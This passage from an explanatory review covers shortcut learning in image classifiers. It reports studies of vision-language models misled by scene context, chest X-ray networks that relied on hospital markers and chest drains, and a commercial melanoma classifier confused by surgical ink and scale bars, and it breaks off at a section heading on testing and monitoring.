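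The steady decline depends on how Bersch and colleagues measured distance. They derived it from the weights of image classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve. Some backgrounds, mostly of human surroundings, even helped more when they were less related to the object.

An analysis of one vision transformer suggests that information about the object is not always lost when the network gets the answer wrong. In some of these cases, many image patches still indicated the right object, but the network did not use this in its final answer. A simple rule that used the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though the researchers measured this on the same images they had used to develop the rule.

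Models that answer questions in words often rely on which objects usually appear together. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and three other models whether certain objects were in a photograph. The models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, for 50 questions about objects that suited the scene. Their scores fell to about 60 for 50 questions about the same photographs where the correct answer went against what the scene suggested. GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

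Li and colleagues blamed only the clash with the scene because the photographs were the same, but the questions concerned different objects, some of which may have been smaller or harder to see. For their larger test of 2,000 questions, they deliberately chose objects from the smaller half of those in each photograph. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on this test.

Editing the photographs allows a more direct comparison. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports how accurately models judged whether an object was present in original photographs and in versions altered to contradict expectations. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 57.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 88.8% to 62.3%. Most of GPT-5's errors on the altered versions were answers that the usual scene would suggest. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also altered images and found that the models they tested were susceptible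 to such associations to varying degrees.

Nobody can list every such cue in a model's training data, which may include billions of web images. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from 11,225 wrong answers by GPT-4o. They had the model and then human reviewers pick out those that a spurious cue might explain. For each one, they generated pictures with and without the suspected cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. They kept 124 cues that lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

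| Model | Original questions with a cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score in the first column is low partly because the questions came from its own errors. The other models also did worse than guessing, so they shared many of its associations. Warning GPT-4o about spurious cues raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run. All the question-answering models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

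### When the background is good evidence

People use backgrounds too, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Li and colleagues treat the scene as a prior, meaning a starting estimate that the view of the object should then correct. For two possible answers, the rule is

final odds = odds from the scene × strength of the evidence from the object

Suppose that, on beaches, a large brown animal is ten times as likely to be a horse as a cow. A blurred shape that fits both equally well leaves the odds at 10 to 1, so a horse is the sensible guess. A clear view might show features 1,000 times as common in cows as in horses, which would make the odds 100 to 1 for a cow.

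A background becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it so heavily that even a clear view of the object cannot correct the answer, or when the background predicts the label only where the training images came from. Each camera trap recorded its own mix of species, so a particular slope or bush could help a network guess the animal at that camera and mislead it at another. When a frame is too dark to identify the animal, biologists instead flip through neighbouring frames and follow its movement against the fixed background.

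Discouraging a model from using context can lower its overall performance. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on pictures that contained misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. The drop suggests that the same associations had often led it to the right answer.

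## Chest X-ray classifiers that read the hospital and the treatment

A chest X-ray contains traces of where and how a hospital took it. Technicians put a letter or metal token in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, and they often use portable machines for patients too ill to leave the ward. Tubes from treatment also appear in the image. A classifier can use any of these details as a spurious cue. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that such cues had inflated classifiers' scores for detecting pneumonia, collapsed lungs and COVID-19.

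### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They reproduced CheXNet, a pneumonia detector built on a 121-layer convolutional network, and trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both.

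The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

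The two networks, each trained on X-rays from one hospital, did worse on X-rays from the other. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are imprecise.

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images. The pooled score was higher because it also included comparisons between patients from different hospitals, and pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%).

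### A rule that uses only the hospital

Suppose that hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, with pneumonia in 30% of A's and 1% of B's.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 300 | 700 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 990 |

A rule that ignores the lungs gives every image from A a score of 0.30 and every image from B a score of 0.01. About 96.8% of the pneumonia images come from A (300 of 310), and 58.6% of the other images come from B (990 of 1,690). A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is

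0.968 × 0.586 + ½ × (0.968 × 0.414 + 0.032 × 0.586) = 0.78

Within each hospital, every image has the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The rule can't tell a sick patient from a healthy one in either hospital, even though it looks fairly good on the pooled images.

When Zech and colleagues applied such a rule to their pooled test images, it had an AUROC of 0.861. This is higher than in the example, mainly because nearly three quarters of the images came from NIH, where pneumonia was rare.

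A network can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal token in the corner was a strong cue, but removing it would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions each indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that differences in scanning, processing and compression also contributed.

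The researchers built five training sets to test whether the pneumonia networks used the difference in disease rates between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
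|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the networks did about equally well on the pooled images and the Indiana images. As the rates diverged, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The fall is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases, but the widening gap between the two scores is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

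The evidence from the unaltered data is less clear. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, and most of the hospital's patients were inpatients. These differences in labels and patients could explain part of the drop in performance between hospitals. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling the data did not obviously make it a worse detector. But its score on the pooled test greatly exaggerated how good it was. With a threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 70.6% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test but only 23.0% in Indiana.

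These were research models in a simulated screening task, and no hospital was using them to treat patients. A developer could have spotted the problem without data from an outside hospital by scoring the models separately on each of the two training hospitals.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Hospitals also take X-rays after inserting the drain, so many images labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain.

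Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network trained on the NIH images might learn to detect the drain. In an emergency department, it could then miss new patients, who did not have a drain yet. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured the effect in a public research copy of CheXNet in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed that many of the cases the network missed had no drain. He then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had one.

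| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the network was worst at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis. This weakness was not visible in the overall AUROC of 0.87, which matched the published result for CheXNet.

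Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, which is hard to reconcile with the AUROC scores. If the cases with drains and the cases without them are compared with the same images of people without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by the number of cases. That average would be 0.91 if 80% of the cases had drains, but the reported overall score was 0.87, which would fit a share of about 60%.

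The gap between the groups doesn't prove that the network used the drain. Cases without a drain may be harder to see, and the researchers also named label quality and the smaller number of such cases as possible causes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds more specific evidence. The networks it examined gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, even among patients without the condition. Adding a drain to an image or erasing one, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag, would be a more direct test.

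Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also showed that software could have helped find the problem. Their program clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's features and compared the clusters' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few. A person still had to look at the images to see what distinguished the clusters, and the method did not separate the groups well in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

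Testing at an outside hospital might not have exposed this shortcut, because hospitals everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues noted that models relying on common medical practice may work well at new sites and still have little clinical value. A developer would have had to test the model separately on patients with and without drains to find the problem.

### Drains in a newer vision-language model

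MedCLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on X-rays and radiology reports. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for signs that it relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 small linear classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. They trained each probe to detect pneumothorax from the features at that depth.

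The final probe's AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without them. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two studies are hard to compare. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared patients who had drains only with each other. A drain's presence can't help a classifier in that comparison, so the small gap is no evidence that the model ignores drains.

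They also measured confidence, defined as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. The probes' confidence was low and similar for all groups until the 13th probe, where it began to differ between groups. Among images without pneumothorax, confidence was then higher for those with a drain. A drain is confined to one place in the image, and earlier experiments had found that artificial cues of this kind, such as a coloured square, affected confidence in late layers.

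This evidence is only suggestive. The probes were overconfident in general, and a pattern that resembles a shortcut may have another cause. The drain labels were also poor. For images without pneumothorax, a program had produced the labels, and it found drains in 46% of these images, which seems implausibly many. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves and found drains in three that the program had labelled "no drain". They tested MedCLIP on public image collections, not in a hospital.

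Other researchers have the same difficulty with labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses drains to test a method for reducing shortcuts. The researchers also had to train a drain detector, and they discarded every image for which its prediction was uncertain.

### COVID-19 detectors with two sources of images

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. COVID-19 images were scarce, so many developers took all of theirs from one source and the rest of their images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Reweighting can't correct this because, as with Ribeiro's wolves and huskies, the training images contain no exceptions to the pattern.

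DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way these groups did. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH images. The second, from the Valencia region of Spain, combined 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals with 96,270 other images from one hospital.

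Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second dataset, which came from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own test images and poorly on the first dataset, although the researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to cause fewer problems because its images came from one region.

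DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. They tried simpler models, including AlexNet and a linear classifier that used fixed features from an ImageNet network, but these did no better at the outside hospitals. The two sources of COVID-19 images also differed medically, because X-rays in scientific papers are more likely to show visible signs of the disease. But the drop remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

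### Attribution maps and counterfactual images

To find out which cues the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues first computed attribution maps with a method called expected gradients. It compares an image x with many reference images x′, which in this case were training images without COVID-19. The importance of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here f is the network's score, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the program has moved from the reference towards the image. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in the image and 0.1 in every reference, and the score always rises by 5 for each unit of that pixel's brightness. The pixel's importance is then (0.9 − 0.1) × 5 = 4.

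The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the side markers, arrows drawn on published images, the image edges, and the diaphragm. Such maps can mislead, as the watermark experiments showed, so the researchers looked for other evidence.

Their second method produced counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray might have looked if it had come from the other group. For this they used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Generator G turned images without COVID-19 into images that resembled the COVID-19 ones, and generator F did the reverse. Training also penalised the generators if converting an image there and back did not restore the original:

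‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖

Here x is an image without COVID-19 and y is one with it. The penalty discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the groups.

The GANs made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. Because the GANs learned from the images and not from the classifiers, these changes show which cues were available but not which ones the classifiers used. However, the classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new group, so the changes included most of the cues they relied on.

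Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited individual images. They swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the first image and rose about a million-fold for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's score as much, and only four raised the second's more. In another image without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These tests give the most direct evidence that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, though each result comes from only one or two images.

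The group estimated that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for some of the networks' performance, but less than half.

It is not entirely clear whether anyone used such models on patients. DeGrave said in a news article from the University of Washington, Allen School (2021) that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. But several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the models with this weakness, and the article does not establish whether they used it for care or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found few clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and describes shortcut learning as a major reason.

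### An attention head that responds to lettering

Vision transformers can respond strongly to text on X-rays even before they have been trained on any X-rays. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which uses weights to set how much information from each image patch passes to the next layer. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (October 2026) examined all 144 heads of a transformer trained on ordinary photographs. On 200 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 and other conditions, one head stood out because it often gave a very large weight to a single patch.

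In 123 of the 200 images (62%), the head's weight on the top left corner, where hospitals often put text, was more than twice its average weight on the centre. When the researchers replaced the corner with artificial tissue texture, the head's average weight on the lungs rose by 52% in these images and hardly changed in the others. They found similar heads in two other transformers.

This is good evidence that the head responds to lettering, but not that any diagnosis depends on it. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest conditions, the diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images with the corner effect and 5.2% of those without it. When they switched off three heads, it changed for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively.

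They argued that removing a few heads has no specific effect because other parts of the network must contain the same information. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the network detects the text but does not use it for diagnosis. Checking whether erasing the text changes the diagnosis would help decide between the two explanations, but the researchers reported only how erasing it affected attention. They studied publicly available models and none in clinical use.

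### Cues that experts miss or cannot see

A radiologist can see a side marker or a line of text but may not think of it as a cue. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. They discovered why only when they looked through the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model for a single hospital could have used the scanner as a shortcut.

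Other cues are invisible even to people looking for them. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' recorded race from medical images in which radiologists could not recognise it. The experiment shows that the images contain this information, not that diagnostic networks use it. But if the diagnosis or the quality of the labels varies with race in the training data, a network could use race as a cue, and experts could not rule this out by inspecting the images.

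### What developers could have tested

The usual safeguard is to test a network on X-rays from another hospital. Such a test revealed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 networks, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that passing it is not enough. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed through the body from front to back or back to front, in X-rays from outside hospitals as well. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network can use sex as a cue and still pass.

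Developers can also mask the lungs in every image, train a new network on what is left, and test it on other masked images. If the new network still detects a lung disease well, the images contain cues outside the lungs. This check needs no second hospital, and developers could have done it before publishing any of the pneumonia or COVID-19 models. But it doesn't show that the original network uses those cues, and some of them may be medically relevant, such as the position of a patient too ill to stand.

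The two tests detect different cues, and either can miss one:

| Cue | Test at an outside hospital | Test with the lungs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Markers or processing specific to one hospital | Likely to reveal it | Likely to reveal it |
| Chest drain | May miss it, because drains are common everywhere | May miss it, because the mask hides much of the tube |
| Patient's sex | May miss it if sex is linked to the disease there too | May reveal it from the outline of the body |

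Showing the network only the lungs may not remove the bias, because scanning and processing leave traces across the whole image. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying them. They still found a bias linked to the source of the images.

Developers can also check a dataset before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, that property is a possible shortcut. The study found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Finding no shortcuts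 rules out only the properties tested. One of the three collections supplied the Spanish COVID-19 images, which DeGrave and colleagues had found to be a problem when combined with images from another collection.

### Removing a cue that developers know about

Once developers know the cue, they can try to keep it from influencing the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (February 2026) compared several ways of doing so in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, for example with most effusions in men and most normal images from women.

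Rebalancing repeats images of the rarer combinations until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. Disentanglement changes the network instead. In this study, the network reduced each image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis (z₁) and two for the patient's sex (z₂). Training minimised

classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The researchers tried several measures, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information. Both are zero when the pairs are independent.

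The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, on test images with no link between sex and diagnosis and on images with the link reversed. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the numbers meant for the diagnosis (chance is 50%).

| Method | No link | Link reversed | Sex identified from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79 | 46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67% |
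| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52% |

With the link reversed, standard training did slightly worse than guessing, which is strong evidence that the network relied on sex. Rebalancing recovered nearly all of the lost performance. The best disentanglement methods removed much more of the information about sex from the diagnostic features, but they scored only one point higher than rebalancing, well within the variation between training runs. Their advantage was clearer on eye scans to which the researchers had added an artificial cue.

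The researchers created the strong link between sex and diagnosis themselves, so the benchmark is a controlled test and not evidence about a model in clinical use. Like group DRO, all of these methods need a label for the cue on every training image. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, but the NIH collection came without labels for chest drains, so people had to add them later by looking at the images.

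## A skin cancer classifier on the market that mistook ink for melanoma

The faulty chest X-ray networks were research models. A convolutional network that helps doctors recognise melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, was already approved as a medical device in Europe when researchers found that surgical ink could mislead it. Surgeons mark the skin around a lesion with this ink, usually violet, before an operation.

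### The same moles with and without ink

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. The German company FotoFinder sells the network as Moleanalyzer-Pro. The network gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer treats 0.5 or more as suspicious. It was trained on more than 120,000 photographs with known diagnoses.

In 2018, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019) photographed each of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet markings. They then cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network flagged, and specificity is the share of benign moles it cleared.

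| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, but the AUROC barely fell. This can happen when ink raises the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike. Suppose a benign mole scores 0.35 and a melanoma 0.70. If ink adds 0.20 to both, the melanoma still ranks higher, so the AUROC stays the same. But the mole now scores 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it becomes a false alarm.

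Cropping reduced false alarms to well below the level in the photographs without ink, so it must have done more than remove the ink. The lesion fills more of a cropped picture, and other things in the surrounding skin may also have caused false alarms. Comparing the photographs with and without ink gives a better estimate of the effect of ink alone.

The group suggested that ink had appeared mostly around melanomas in the training images, which may have led the network to associate the two. That is plausible, because doctors mark lesions they plan to remove, but the experiment did not test it. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford, described a similar problem to The Daily Beast. Dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, so a research network Novoa had helped develop was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler.

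The errors with ink were false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary surgery. A network that treats ink as a sign of melanoma might also treat the absence of ink as a sign that a lesion is benign, which would be more dangerous because it could lead the network to miss melanomas. The network missed only one of the 23 melanomas without ink, but 23 cases are too few to rule this out.

### Scale bars

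The researchers then tested scale bars, the small rulers that some dermatoscope systems add to a photograph. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), they digitally added six manufacturers' designs to photographs of 130 lesions, so nothing else in the pictures changed.

Without a scale bar, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six scale bar designs lowered the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the network flagged every benign mole. Two designs also significantly lowered the AUROC, in one case to 0.520, which is close to chance. Those two designs therefore disrupted the ranking of the lesions as well as raising their scores.

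By then, the network had learned from more than 150,000 photographs, so a larger training set had not made it ignore objects beside the lesion. If it had learned that any ruler indicates melanoma, all six designs should have increased false alarms. It may instead have responded to details of particular designs, but the test doesn't show which details.

Both studies recommended keeping the cue out of photographs given to the network, although the second allowed scale bars if developers took specific measures to counter their effect. This requires no retraining, but it makes doctors responsible for avoiding a fault they can't detect from the score.

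### Classifying moles that the network cannot see

If the surroundings of a lesion reveal the diagnosis, a network should be able to classify photographs in which the lesion is hidden. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested this on the two collections that dominated research at the time. They used 2,594 photographs from the ISIC Archive, an international collection, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching resource. They trained and tested networks on four versions of the photographs:

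1. The whole photograph.
2. The photograph with the lesion blacked out, so that only its outline and the surrounding skin remained.
3. The photograph with a black rectangle over the lesion, which hid the outline but not the approximate size.
4. The photograph with a square of at least 250 × 250 pixels over the lesion. The whole image was 299 × 299 pixels, so the square usually covered about 70% of it.

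Accuracy fell at each step, but even on the fourth version the networks did much better than chance. Their AUROC was above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on a separate set of 100 photographs. As a check, the researchers trained a network on completely black images, and its AUROC was 0.50.

The comparison with dermatologists makes the networks look better than they were, because many of the teaching photographs were unusually clear examples. On the Atlas, a standard seven-point checklist scored from each lesion's recorded features had an AUROC of 0.917. Comparing the networks with chance, an AUROC of 0.50, is more informative.

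The fourth version also left some clues about the lesion, because very large lesions still had larger rectangles and the skin around a melanoma may contain medical evidence, such as sun damage. Bissoto and colleagues thought the remaining skin was unlikely to hold useful medical information, because the standard diagnostic rules rely on the lesion itself. They blamed biases from how people had taken and selected the photographs, but did not identify the cues.

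Like the experiment with masked lungs, this one shows only that cues were available, whereas the ink and scale-bar tests show that one commercial product used cues outside the lesion.

Bissoto and colleagues also trained networks on ISIC photographs and tested them on the Atlas. The networks did worse there, but even with the lesion covered they still did much better than chance. The researchers suspected that the two collections shared some biases. An external test can therefore miss a shortcut that both collections share, as it can with chest drains.

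In another experiment, they gave networks maps of the structures that dermatologists look for inside a lesion. Adding these maps to the photographs did not improve the results, and networks given only the maps did worse than those given only the surrounding skin. The maps were less detailed than the notes in the Atlas, so they may not have contained enough information for a diagnosis.

Later work identified some of the cues. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites a study by Agnieszka Mikołajczyk and colleagues, which found that artefacts such as black frames and ruler marks correlated strongly with the type of lesion. The 2023 paper also reports that Bissoto's group later found existing methods for removing bias inadequate for skin lesions. An audit described in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) found that hair and the pinkness of the surrounding skin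 influenced at least one melanoma classifier.

### Why older systems removed hair

Developers of engineered systems had been removing hair from skin images since the 1990s. Their programs usually began by tracing the border of the lesion. *Lesion Border Detection in Dermoscopy Images* (2010) explains that programs calculated features such as asymmetry and border irregularity directly from this outline, and that other important features depended on its accuracy. Hair could ruin this first step by stopping a program from finding the right mole, according to Nguyen, Lee and Atkins in *Segmentation of light and dark hair in dermoscopic images*.

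The best-known remedy was DullRazor (Lee, 1997, *DULLRAZOR(R)*), a program that looks for thin, dark structures, replaces their pixels with values interpolated from the skin on either side, and smooths the result. *An Overview of Melanoma Detection in Dermoscopy Images* (Mishra and Celebi, 2016) describes another approach, in which a program marks the areas covered by hair or gel, then either ignores them when it looks for signs of melanoma or discards any signs it finds there.

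Developers who took these steps knew which objects appeared in the photographs, but they did not necessarily foresee shortcuts. They worried that hair would hide the lesion or spoil the outline. A shortcut instead requires a correlation between the object and the diagnosis. Hair can spoil an outline even if it is equally common on benign moles and melanomas, while a ruler that correlates with the diagnosis can be a spurious cue without touching the lesion.

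Removing artefacts could still prevent some shortcuts by accident. If a program erases hair before calculating features, the classifier is less likely to learn from it. Measuring only the area inside the lesion's border would also exclude ink on the surrounding skin, provided the program draws the border correctly. A network that receives the whole photograph has neither protection unless its developers add one.

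The early stages also make some faults easier to notice, since a person can see when a program has traced a hair or an ink line instead of a mole. Developers could respond by excluding such images. In *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues*, the researchers reduced a set of 668 images to 349 by removing those with hair, surgical ink or other features that prevented the program from calculating its measurements. This avoided the ink problem, but the program could not handle many of the photographs that doctors take.

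The older approach was also much less accurate. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2020) compared Moleanalyzer-Pro with the same company's 2004 product, which used engineered features, on 1,981 lesions from clinical practice, 281 of them malignant.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered features, 2004 | 53.4% | 86.6% | 0.738 |
| Convolutional network, 2018 | 77.6% | 95.3% | 0.945 |

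The comparison doesn't show how ink would have affected the older product.

### A different kind of failure in Thai clinics

Systems can also fail in use for reasons other than shortcuts. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Emma Beede and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system checked photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes and had been highly accurate in earlier tests.

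The system rejected poor-quality photographs to avoid unreliable diagnoses, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Most clinics had no room they could darken properly for eye photography, and nurses had many patients to screen. When the system rejected a photograph, the patient might have to travel to see a specialist, even if the nurse thought the image was clear enough. Clinics had to upload the photographs for analysis, so slow internet connections caused further delays.

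The Thai nurses could see these problems because the system flagged photographs it could not grade. With the ink shortcut, a doctor receives an ordinary-looking score. Each false alarm looks like those the network produces without ink, and a benign biopsy result does not show why the score was high.

### How often do people find shortcuts in use?

Winkler and colleagues found the ink shortcut after the product's release, through a planned experiment rather than from complaints or injuries. Their finding is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary use reveals such faults.

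A later test of the same product shows how hard it can be to explain poor results in clinics. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 373 suspicious lesions at two Australian clinics. Doctors removed every lesion, and pathologists confirmed 114 melanomas. The network flagged 72 of these (a sensitivity of 63.2%) and cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions (a specificity of 53.7%). Its AUROC was about 0.6 at both clinics. According to Miller and colleagues, American and European studies of the product had reported sensitivities of 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities of 78.8% to 88.9%.

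These results don't show that the network relied on a shortcut. The test included only lesions that experienced doctors found suspicious, so the benign ones were probably harder to recognise than ordinary moles. The melanomas were all at an early stage, none more than 1 mm deep. Miller and colleagues suggested that the training images might not suit Australian patients, but they could not check because the company had released little information about the images.

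Evidence gathered before a product's release is often limited too. Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the public documents, 505 of them (56%) had clinical performance studies and 218 (24%) had none. Even when a manufacturer has done a study, the overall score can hide a weakness, as it did with the chest drains.

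After a device is released, recalls and reports of harm provide evidence of problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason for recall, but that category can include ordinary software bugs as well as shortcuts.

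Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events, which contains reports of injuries and malfunctions. A few products accounted for nearly all the reports about AI-enabled devices. They concluded that the reporting system was poorly suited to finding problems specific to machine learning, such as lower accuracy on patients who differ from those in the training data.

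The small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts are rare. An adverse event report usually describes one patient, but a shortcut appears as a difference between groups of images. In the ink experiment, the false-alarm rate was 16% without ink and 54% with it. To find that difference in routine use, a clinic would have to record which photographs contained ink, obtain reliable diagnoses and compare the two groups. A doctor reporting a single false alarm would have little reason to mention the ink.

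### Rules on testing and monitoring

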